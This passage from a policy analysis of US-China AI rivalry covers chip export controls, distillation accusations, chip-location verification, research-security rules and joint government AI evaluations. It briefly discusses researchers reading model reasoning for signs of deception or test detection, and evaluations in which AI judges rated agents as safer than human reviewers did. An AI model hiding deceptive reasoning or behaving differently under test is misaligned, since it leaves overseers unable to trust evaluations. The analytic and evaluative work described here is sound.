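In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 chips with the same score, about 21 times the limit. The limit is far below what a leading developer uses, but well above what many alignment experiments need. A joint experiment on 64 rented chips would not reach it by itself. But if a data centre's other Chinese customers already used 720, those 64 would take it over the limit, and the operator might turn the researchers away.

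BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury was therefore tightening access to chips while its secretary worked separately on an incident channel with China. Trump and Xi still discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect.

### China's answers

China controls most of the world's refining of rare earths, metals needed for magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. That October it announced wider controls, including case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips and for research on AI with possible military uses. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended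 its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by those on it. Each government could restrict exports that the other could not easily replace, which gave both a reason to bargain.

China has also tried to make its own chips. This effort, like its semiconductor funds, began before the American controls, so the controls cannot explain all of it. But they gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy domestic chips, which were often slower. Relaxing a control evidently does not undo its effects quickly. When the United States reopened sales, China held back the imports, and Chinese chips were taking over the market by August 2026, according to James.

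On 16 October 2026 China moved to control its AI technology as well. A Ministry of Commerce notice (商务部, 2026) proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministry accepted comments until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, anyone who transfers or licenses one of these technologies abroad must first tell the ministry who will receive it, what it is for and how much they expect to be paid.

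The ministry gave safety as its first reason for the AI controls. It said that tools for writing malicious code could harm national security and "the common security of humanity" if terrorists or other non-state groups obtained them, and that it wanted AI to stay under human control. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report this explanation and the planned treatment of different activities:

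| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Using technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | No control |
| Using a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface | Not an export of the model's technology |
| New open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards | Near-automatic licence |
| Running a restricted model on computers abroad | Licence, easier if the company uses its own cloud |
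| Exporting technology for finding software flaws with AI | Licence |
| Exporting technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI | Ban |

The open-source exemption covers only what is already public, so a developer still needs the near-automatic licence to release anything new that is on the list. Early signs suggest the system works quickly. On 22 October an account linked to Chinese state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

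Most joint safety work would remain possible under the draft. Researchers could still exchange published alignment papers, and an American institute could test a Chinese model through its API. Tests for dangerous cyber skills would be harder to share, since they may include methods that the draft restricts or bans. A sample of malicious code from an AI incident might be easier to send, because the ministry said the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The ministry did not say whether code counts as a product.

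Safety cannot be the only motive, because the same draft would ban exports of technology for making a new type of solar panel, which poses no threat to anyone's survival. The Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who said that China needed to prevent the loss of core technologies now that it exports technology as well as imports it. The AI controls had also been in preparation for some time. That summer Trivium China, a research firm, discussed reports that the ministry had been talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls.

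The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, but it also noted that other major economies already had such controls. American controls are therefore a plausible influence, at least as a precedent. Even without the economic security framing, rivalry would have given China some reason to protect its best models once foreigners wanted them. The framing more clearly explains why the same document, under the same ministry, covers both solar panels and malicious code.

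### Accusations of copying

Chip controls are less effective if a company can copy another company's model instead of developing its own from scratch. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to an existing model and trains a new model to produce similar answers. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors distill their models, which their terms of use forbid.

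On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the firms have extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of text, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The firms allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around American companies' ban on users in China.

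The agencies gave unusually specific details. They alleged, for example, that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But some of the details are inconsistent. The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This may be only a mistake about dates or versions, and Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations, but the inconsistency is a reason not to treat every item in the advisory as established.

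China denied the claims the next day. The foreign ministry called them unfounded and urged more cooperation on AI (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). In a harsher response, the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the United States. It accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

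The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking is of little help in this dispute. It covered theft by hacking, but a company that distils a model may pay for access and break the terms of use. The agreement also concerned what governments do or knowingly support, but the American agencies alleged only that Beijing probably knew about the distillation.

The accusation matters to the debate over chip controls because it suggests that China keeps up at least partly by copying American models. DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3 cost about $5.6 million, which many people took as proof that clever engineering could make up for a shortage of chips. That figure excluded earlier research, and the American agencies say it also leaves out the cost of data from distillation. If DeepSeek succeeded mainly through engineering, chip limits will matter less as other companies learn the same methods.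 The limits could still preserve a lead if DeepSeek relied mostly on copying, but only if American companies can keep Chinese developers away from their models.

Bessent took the second view. On the day of the advisory he said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." The agencies described distillation as a threat to American technological leadership. Both could be right, since a company that copies may narrow the gap but stay behind.

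### Does fear of copying hide what safety researchers need?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Safety researchers read this text for signs that a model plans to deceive its users or has detected that it is being tested. The text is also valuable to competitors, because a model trained on it can learn how to solve problems as well as the answers. The American agencies list extracting this reasoning among the advanced methods that Chinese companies use.

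Developers had begun to hide their models' reasoning before the government became involved. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full reasoning, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1's weights and showed the model's reasoning in full. OpenAI also had American competitors, so it would probably have hidden the reasoning even if nobody had framed AI as economic security.

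The advisory also recommends that companies look for suspicious prompts and heavy use by new accounts, then "subtly alter responses" to make suspected copying less useful. An outside safety tester may look very similar to a copier, because both send thousands of unusual questions in a short time. If a company mistook a tester for a copier, the tester could unknowingly evaluate the altered responses and underestimate how dangerous the model is.

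There is no clear evidence that measures against copying have blocked outside testers, and companies could avoid this by registering trusted ones. American institutes could register fairly easily, but a Chinese institute would probably find it harder because the agencies want companies to share intelligence about suspicious users with the US government and its allies. The same monitoring could also catch people who use a model to plan a cyber attack or make a pathogen. Fear of copying has plausibly reduced what outside researchers can see, but the best-documented example has a commercial explanation.

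### Would a longer lead make AI safer?

Supporters of chip controls argue that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese developers would need three months to match a new American model without controls and nine months with them. With controls, American developers could spend up to nine months, rather than three, on testing and repairs without falling behind China.

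There is some evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, and he had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. But smugglers get around the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

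There is much less evidence that anyone uses the extra time for caution. Even a three-month lead would leave room for the 30 days of government access in the voluntary scheme of June 2026, but Trump has cited the lead itself as a reason to avoid further guardrails. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with each other, so a company that delays a model for nine months may lose its customers to an American rival long before a Chinese one catches up. A lead over China would allow time for caution only if the government required all American developers to use it that way, or if they agreed among themselves to do so.

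A government that defined AI mainly as a common hazard could attach such a requirement to the same chip controls. The economic security framing does not prevent this, but it gives officials a reason to treat any delay as a disadvantage.

### Counting and locating chips

Chips could also help two rivals check an agreement. If the United States and China promised not to train models above a certain size, each would want proof that the other was keeping its promise. Nobody can see an algorithm from outside a building, but a large training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and months of work. The checks could have several parts:

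1. Manufacturers record the serial number and buyer of each chip.
2. Each chip proves roughly where it is.
3. Chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training.
4. Inspectors compare these snapshots with the developer's records of the training run.

The third and fourth steps come from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. An inspector would repeat small parts of the training and check whether the results matched, which could reveal a run that the developer had concealed or misreported.

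Locating a chip relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a request and times the reply, which only that chip can produce because it contains a secret key. Nothing travels faster than about 300 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. If someone had moved a chip from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, the round trip between a server in Singapore and the chip would take at least about 25 milliseconds.

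Some pieces of such a system exist for other reasons. Nvidia has developed optional software that can help customers locate their chips, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. Under the H200 rule, laboratories verify what each chip can do, and applicants list the remote users in China and other embargoed countries. The November rule gives data centre operators a strong reason to track how much computing they provide to Chinese companies. A verification agreement would need much of the same information. For now, that information goes only to the US government, so it helps the United States enforce its controls, but China learns nothing from it about American laboratories.

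China has already objected to location checks. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20 and cited calls by American politicians for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. The regulator's concern was reasonable in principle, because a chip that reports its position to a rival may also report other things or let the rival switch it off. Beijing also had an economic reason to make Nvidia's chips look unsafe, since it wanted companies to buy Chinese ones.

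Verification for a joint agreement could be more acceptable than tracking that one side imposes. Engineers from both countries could inspect the design, and the same checks could apply to American data centres. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the more suitable research subjects for rivals to work on together. But American officials have so far promoted location checks as a way to stop smuggling, which has probably made the checks harder to present to China as neutral.

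### A supply that outsiders cannot count

Critics argue that the controls make verification harder by encouraging China to build chips outside the supply chain that others can observe. If Chinese developers bought most of their chips from Nvidia, sales records would give a fairly good idea of how much computing power they had. Chips from Huawei or another Chinese supplier do not appear in those records.

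Suppose China had a million foreign AI chips and 200,000 equally powerful domestic ones. An outsider who could count only the foreign chips would miss one-sixth of the total. If China then replaced half of the foreign chips with domestic ones, the outsider would miss 700,000 of the 1.2 million, or nearly three-fifths. An agreement would then depend much more on Chinese records and on inspections inside Chinese factories.

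The rise of Chinese chips and the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong support this argument. But Beijing would have wanted its own chip industry even without the controls, so the controls probably hastened the loss of oversight more than they created it. They reduce oversight more directly by giving buyers a reason to smuggle chips, which then disappear from the manufacturer's records.

Critics also argue that after years of economic controls, China will see any safety limit as an attempt to hold it back. The commerce ministry's response to the distillation advisory, with its talk of monopoly and suppression, shows how readily officials interpret limits this way. However, that advisory was about American leadership, so the response does not show how China would react to a safety proposal. By contrast, in its October statement announcing new export controls, the ministry called for dialogue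 with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. Chinese officials can evidently resent American controls and still talk about shared dangers, although this does not show which limits they would accept.

### Do allied supply-chain groups work on safety?

The largest recent American effort to coordinate AI supply chains with allies is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and others. It covers critical minerals, chipmaking, energy, data centres and AI models. Its founding declaration deals with secure supplies, investment and keeping sensitive technology from countries of concern, but does not commit members to alignment research, joint testing for dangerous abilities or reporting AI incidents. Several members test models together through a separate network of government institutes.

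Membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee easy access to chips. In November 2026, the United States added licence requirements for five countries, including Singapore, which is a member.

The group could still become useful for safety. Its members include countries that make advanced memory, chipmaking equipment and the materials chip factories need, so they could agree to keep a common register of AI chips. But China would have little reason to trust a register its rivals kept for their own supply security, unless China could check the entries and the register also included American data centres.

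## Joint research on AI safety under research-security rules

Research-security rules can stop an American and a Chinese scientist from writing a paper together, which chip controls seldom do. Governments write these rules to keep foreign states from exploiting their country's research. They cover whom scientists may work with, who gets a visa or a grant, and what researchers may tell a foreign colleague before publication. The United States tightened several of them in 2026. Most depend on who the partner is rather than the research topic, so a harmless safety project can fall under the same ban as a sensitive one.

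### What the American rules cover

Universities check proposed partners against government lists. The Pentagon keeps a list of foreign institutions that it considers a risk to American research, and by August 2026 it had added some of China's most prominent universities, according to China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026). *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also ordered 30 American universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money. The universities ended more than 80 collaborations with Chinese entities, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). The committee gives no breakdown by subject, so it is unclear whether any concerned AI safety.

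The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American computer science, used to judge such partnerships case by case. In July 2026 it announced that its money could no longer support work with Chinese institutions on US restricted lists, or with their employees, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*.

A May 2026 proposal from the White House budget office goes much further and would stop federal grant money from supporting any collaboration with countries the government classes as adversaries, unless a law or a political appointee allows it. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the ban would also cover multinational projects. Stand Up for Science, an advocacy group, warned that a single Chinese researcher in a consortium could force American grant-holders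 to leave. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the ban would extend to indirect costs, the part of a grant that pays for buildings and administration. A professor might therefore have trouble doing the joint work in a university laboratory even with private money.

Congress has been more cautious than the White House. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Congress left the SAFE Research Act out of the defence act for 2026. The bill would have denied grants to researchers with broadly defined ties to hostile foreign entities. A law that Trump signed on 2 September 2026 blocks the budget office's proposal until 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

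Visa rules determine which foreign researchers can work in American laboratories. Since 2020, a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military from entering the country. In May 2025 the State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but in August Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

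Export controls also apply to conversation. If an American engineer explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in California, the law treats it as an export to China. The law broadly exempts fundamental research, meaning work whose results the researchers are free to publish and intend to share. A company's secret training method does not qualify. If the colleague's university is on the Commerce Department's export blacklist, even ordinary unpublished technology can require a licence.

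These rules have both military and economic purposes. The Pentagon would probably keep a list of risky institutions even if nobody spoke of economic security. The economic framing more plausibly explains why similar bans have spread to civilian science. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, said the audits showed that institutions should "prioritize America's technological dominance", and he wants every research agency to follow the Pentagon. But the budget office's proposal would also favour American institutions over those of allies, so rivalry with China is not the only reason for it.

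### The science agreement of December 2024

The United States and China signed an agreement on science and technology in January 1979, when they established diplomatic relations. It gave their agencies a framework for joint work, and China also saw it as a sign of support for cooperation between universities. The joint work included a long study that helped prevent millions of birth defects, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*. The agreement lapsed in August 2024 after several temporary extensions. On 13 December, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the two governments renewed it for five years.

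The revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement is much narrower than the previous version. It covers only basic research and excludes work to develop critical and emerging technologies (McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). Those technologies include AI and quantum computing, according to SecurityWeek. The agreement also applies only to work between governments, and American officials have to clear technological projects within their own government first (China IPR, 2025, *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement*).

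The United States also obtained two additions. Under one, neither side should arbitrarily detain the other's scientists or stop them from leaving the country. The other is an annex on exchanging government data, which has been harder to get out of China since its Data Security Law of 2021.

An alignment experiment by an American and a Chinese university therefore falls outside the agreement, both because of its subject and because neither partner is a government body. The agreement does not forbid the experiment, so the scientists can go ahead if the grant and export rules allow it, but they have no official text to reassure a compliance office. The promise not to detain visiting scientists does not cover them either, since it applies only to activities under the agreement.

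The two governments kept basic science and dropped AI in the same negotiation, so rivalry alone cannot explain the result. How officials classified each subject evidently mattered. But a military framing could also have excluded AI, because AI has many military uses.

The narrowing, which left out AI, may have saved the rest of the agreement and so helped joint work in other sciences. CSIS suggests that it may have been meant to reduce opposition in Washington, where Moolenaar condemned even the narrower version. There has still been little joint work. CSIS found in 2025 that cooperation between the governments was still "highly constrained", and China IPR cited press reports that the State Department planned to close the office that handles such agreements.

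### Which safety research could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues screen joint work by subject. They rate four areas of technical AI safety by how far each would expose the partners to the four dangers described earlier:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opening for damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about an AI system) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
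| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols suit rivals best, but they do not advise against the other two. No rating is worse than moderate.

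The ratings are Bucknall and colleagues' own judgements, supported by examples rather than measurements. Some are low because the researchers assume the partners would avoid sensitive topics. They do not consider how much each area would improve safety, and they do not rate alignment research or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Two of the researchers have a stake in the subject because they work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists.

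Their criteria are easier to judge when applied to specific projects. Suppose an American and a Chinese university build a tool that checks how much computing power a developer used to train a model. They test it on a small, openly available model and on chips that anyone can buy.

- **Advancing AI everywhere.** The tool counts computation and does nothing to improve the model.
- **Helping the rival more.** Each side learns only a figure that both agreed to reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with cameras of a fixed resolution.
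- **Exposing other secrets.** An inspector in a commercial data centre could learn about its security systems, but a university cluster has much less to hide.
- **Opening for damage.** One partner could build in a hidden flaw that would later let its government fake compliance. The partners can reduce this risk by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find faults.

This project is reasonably safe. Doing it jointly also helps, because neither government would easily trust a tool the other had built alone.

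Suppose the same universities tested whether unreleased American and Chinese models could help someone shut down a power grid. To make the test realistic, they would need to know how real grids are protected, which neither government wants to reveal to the other. They would also share elicitation techniques that could improve the partner's models, and scores that could guide anyone who wanted to build a weapon for such an attack. Each side would need access to the other's model, which it could try to copy or tamper with. This project does badly on all four criteria. It would be safer for each country to test its own models and tell the other only what kind of danger it had found.

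American grant rules make no such distinction. The NSF's ban would stop both projects if the Chinese university were on a restricted list and neither if it were not, though export controls might still block the second. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that few existing screening tools account for the particular technology.

### Does sharing alignment methods help a competitor?

Alignment methods are a harder case than either example because many of them, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also make a model more useful. The best-known evidence comes from a language model that OpenAI trained with this method in 2022. People preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, even though it had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

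The usual reply to the worry about helping a rival is that the rival can read about such methods anyway. OpenAI published this method, and developers in China and elsewhere adopted it. Likewise, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a form of reinforcement learning in 2024 that needs less computing power, and American researchers soon used it.

This reply is stronger when the method would have been published without the joint project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method is worth 6 to a rival and that reading the published paper gives it 5 of that. Working with the inventors then adds only 1, from the practical tricks that papers leave out. If the inventors would otherwise have kept the method secret, working with them gives the rival all 6. The reply therefore works well for universities, which publish most of their work, and badly for companies that keep their best training methods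 secret.

The reply also weakens the case for joint work. If publication already spreads a safety method, a joint project adds little for safety either. But publication cannot provide a result that both sides trust because they produced it together. This is another reason to start with verification rather than alignment methods.

Joint work can also show each country what the other knows. In China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), Stanford physicist Steven Kivelson says that Chinese laboratories lead the world in many aspects of making and testing certain quantum materials, so he would lose a lot without them. This argument is weaker for AI safety, where most work has come from American researchers without foreign co-authors, according to Bucknall and colleagues. China therefore probably has more to learn from an exchange than the United States does,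 which gives officials who worry about relative gains a stronger case against joint work in AI safety than in physics.

Research may not circulate freely, either. Stand Up for Science argues that the budget office's proposal would disqualify federally funded work from the fundamental research exemption, because the funding would come with limits on who may take part in it. Published results would stay public, but scientists might then need licences to discuss unfinished work with foreign colleagues. The government has not said that it shares this interpretation.

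### Evidence that investigations discouraged joint work

The main evidence on how research security affects scientists comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases, only 19 of which included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese ties from universities or funders. The department ended the programme in February 2022, after critics said it treated scientists of Chinese origin as suspects.

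*Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these scientists, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so these shares could be too high. The survey also measured feelings and intentions, not whether respondents stopped working with China.

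*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion et al., 2023) uses publication records to compare Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the initiative with those whose foreign co-authors were from other countries. After 2018, the first group published papers of lower average quality and turned away from American co-authors. This fits the finding, discussed under biotechnology, that American life scientists with Chinese partners became less productive after the NIH began its investigations.

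Joint publications by American and Chinese scientists have fallen since 2018, while China's work with the European Union has kept growing, according to CSIS. This suggests that the pandemic was not the only cause of the fall, since China's closed borders kept out Europeans as well as Americans. The comparison does not separate the effect of the China Initiative from the effects of tariffs, visa limits and generally worsening relations.

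Joint research on AI safety may have suffered less. In the data Bucknall and colleagues used, China became American researchers' most frequent foreign partner in the field in 2017 and kept that position. The data exclude 2023 and 2024, which were incomplete. But China could have kept first place even if joint work fell, as long as China stayed ahead of Britain.

A newer count by the magazine *WIRED* covers AI research in general. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, 134 of 4,497 papers (3.0%) had authors from both American and Chinese institutions in 2024, and 141 of 5,290 (2.7%) did in 2025. Joint AI research thus continued through several years of chip controls, but both conferences took place before the NSF's ban and the Pentagon's audits.

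Rules can reduce joint work even when they allow exceptions. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment has limited NASA's dealings with China but let the agency seek permission. One analysis that Zhang quotes found that the paperwork "heavily discourages" NASA's leaders from proposing joint projects. Cole Donovan, a former White House science official now at Stand Up for Science, expects universities to react similarly to the budget office's proposal, asking for exceptions only when they absolutely have to. Such losses are hard to count because nobody records the projects that scientists never proposed.

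The studies show fairly clearly that investigations and restrictions harmed joint science. They are less informative about the effect of the economic security framing. The China Initiative explicitly targeted economic espionage, but it began in the same year as the trade war, and none of the studies compares it with a programme that pursued only military secrets.

### Dialogues and joint reports

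Some contacts have continued throughout, including the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series of meetings between senior scientists from China, the United States and other countries. Participants have included the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2023, participants recommended "clear red lines" that would require the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them, according to Wasil and Durgin. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Participants proposed research on verification in Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they called on developers to show that their systems were safe before releasing them.

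The Singapore Consensus (2025) is closer to a research plan. More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from American AI companies and Chinese universities, met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities. They divided the field into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. The document assigns no tasks and provides no money, so a laboratory can agree with all of it without sharing any research.

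The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, reviews the published evidence on what AI can do, its risks and how developers can manage them. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim version of May 2024, along with the EU and the UN. The first full report followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. *Time* reported that the US government commented on drafts of the second report but declined to back it. American scientists still helped to write it.

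All of this work falls in the areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider least risky, and they class reviews such as Bengio's with protocols. The participants discuss published knowledge, so they have few secrets to expose and don't need to run experiments on each other's computers. Their texts give officials in both countries shared terms and a shared account of the evidence. But none of this work tests a new safety method, and governments can ignore the recommendations.

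The budget office's proposal could affect even these contacts. An American professor who used grant-funded time to write a chapter with a Chinese colleague might need an exception, because the ban would cover multinational projects. Scientists at companies and private foundations would not be affected unless they held federal grants.

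## Government AI evaluators and whom they share results with

Some government institutes can test powerful AI models before release because developers give them early access. Scientists from rival countries can review published evidence together, but they rarely get to run such tests. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and put more weight on national security, and the American one also took on duties in the competition with China.

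### New names and new duties

The British institute's first goal was to "explore all the risks" of AI, from social harms such as bias to people losing control of it, according to eWeek. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", but said the institute's work "won't change".

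Ten days later the government told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from" and share its research with allies, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). The statement also said that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

The American institute changed more when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs it to assess "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition, and to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

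| | Duties in 2023 | Duties in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Study all risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of control | Study weapons, cyber attacks and crime, with loss of control still in view |
| United States | Develop standards for safety, security and testing, and for identifying AI-made content | Develop voluntary standards, test for security risks, compare American and rival systems, look for backdoors and foreign influence, oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation |

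Both mandates are about security, but only the American one includes protecting the country's competitive position. Britain's founding texts describe threats from criminals and hostile users but don't name a rival state. The American text also limits CAISI's security tests to "demonstrable risks", with cyber attacks, biology and chemical weapons as examples. It does not mention loss of control. By late 2026, CAISI's website called it "CAISSI", and its duties referred to "SI standards". SI stands for superintelligence, which the Trump administration now uses to mean advanced AI in general.

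### What the international network does

The institutes began to work together formally on 21 November 2024, when ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In the network's *Mission statement* (2024), they said they hoped to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". They compare test methods, run joint tests and publish guidance for other evaluators.

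The first joint test showed why sharing results is useful. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. All three used the same school maths problems and showed the model eight worked examples before each question, but Singapore found that it answered 89.9% correctly, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

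The teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the text, and to limits on answer length. After the correction, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%, mainly because the American team had put more effort into its instructions to the model. None of the teams could have explained these differences from the scores alone.

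The second exercise, published in February 2025, covered two models and ten languages. The third was the largest. It covered agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and the network published it to accompany a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third exercise's two parts.

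Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages, including Mandarin. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people who knew each language checked the verdicts. The agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tasks. The highest rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The judging models disagreed with the human reviewers in 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. An institute that relied on automatic judges could therefore report an agent as safer than it was.

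Britain led the part on cyber attacks. Teams from Britain, Australia and the EU first ran the same hacking tasks on two open models with the same settings. Each team then varied some of the settings, such as the randomness of the answers, the number of attempts or the tools available. More randomness made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. The models solved almost no additional tasks when the limit on the text they could process doubled from 2.5 to 5 million tokens. The testers also found faults in the simulated computers in 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may have been too low.

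The United States did not take part in the second or third exercise. The second took place before Lutnick changed the institute's mandate, so the new mandate cannot explain both absences. The United States remained a member of the network and hosted its meeting in San Diego in December 2025. There the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

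American officials described the network's work in terms of rivalry. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that American participation aims at practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The principles the members agreed on were much more neutral. For example, evaluators should state their purpose, report uncertainty and let others repeat their tests.

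UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice. The guide covers tests that a computer can run and grade. It leaves out several kinds that are more relevant to catastrophic risk, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out an attack. The members plan to work on agents next.

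### Where China stands

China is not a member of the network, although it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. It was already absent when the network began under the Biden administration with "safety" in its name. The later turn to competitiveness therefore did not cause China's absence, though it may have made China harder to admit.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, launched a safety benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for Chinese models in April 2024. CAICT works with an alliance of Chinese AI companies, which helps it get developers to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Its 2026 round also assesses how independently AI can write code. In February 2025, CAICT, Tsinghua University and other institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development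 Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

CAICT and the network work on some of the same problems but have no shared procedure. If CAICT and CAISI published different scores for the same model, outsiders could not tell whether the difference came from politics or from the software that reads the model's answers.

### American tests of Chinese models

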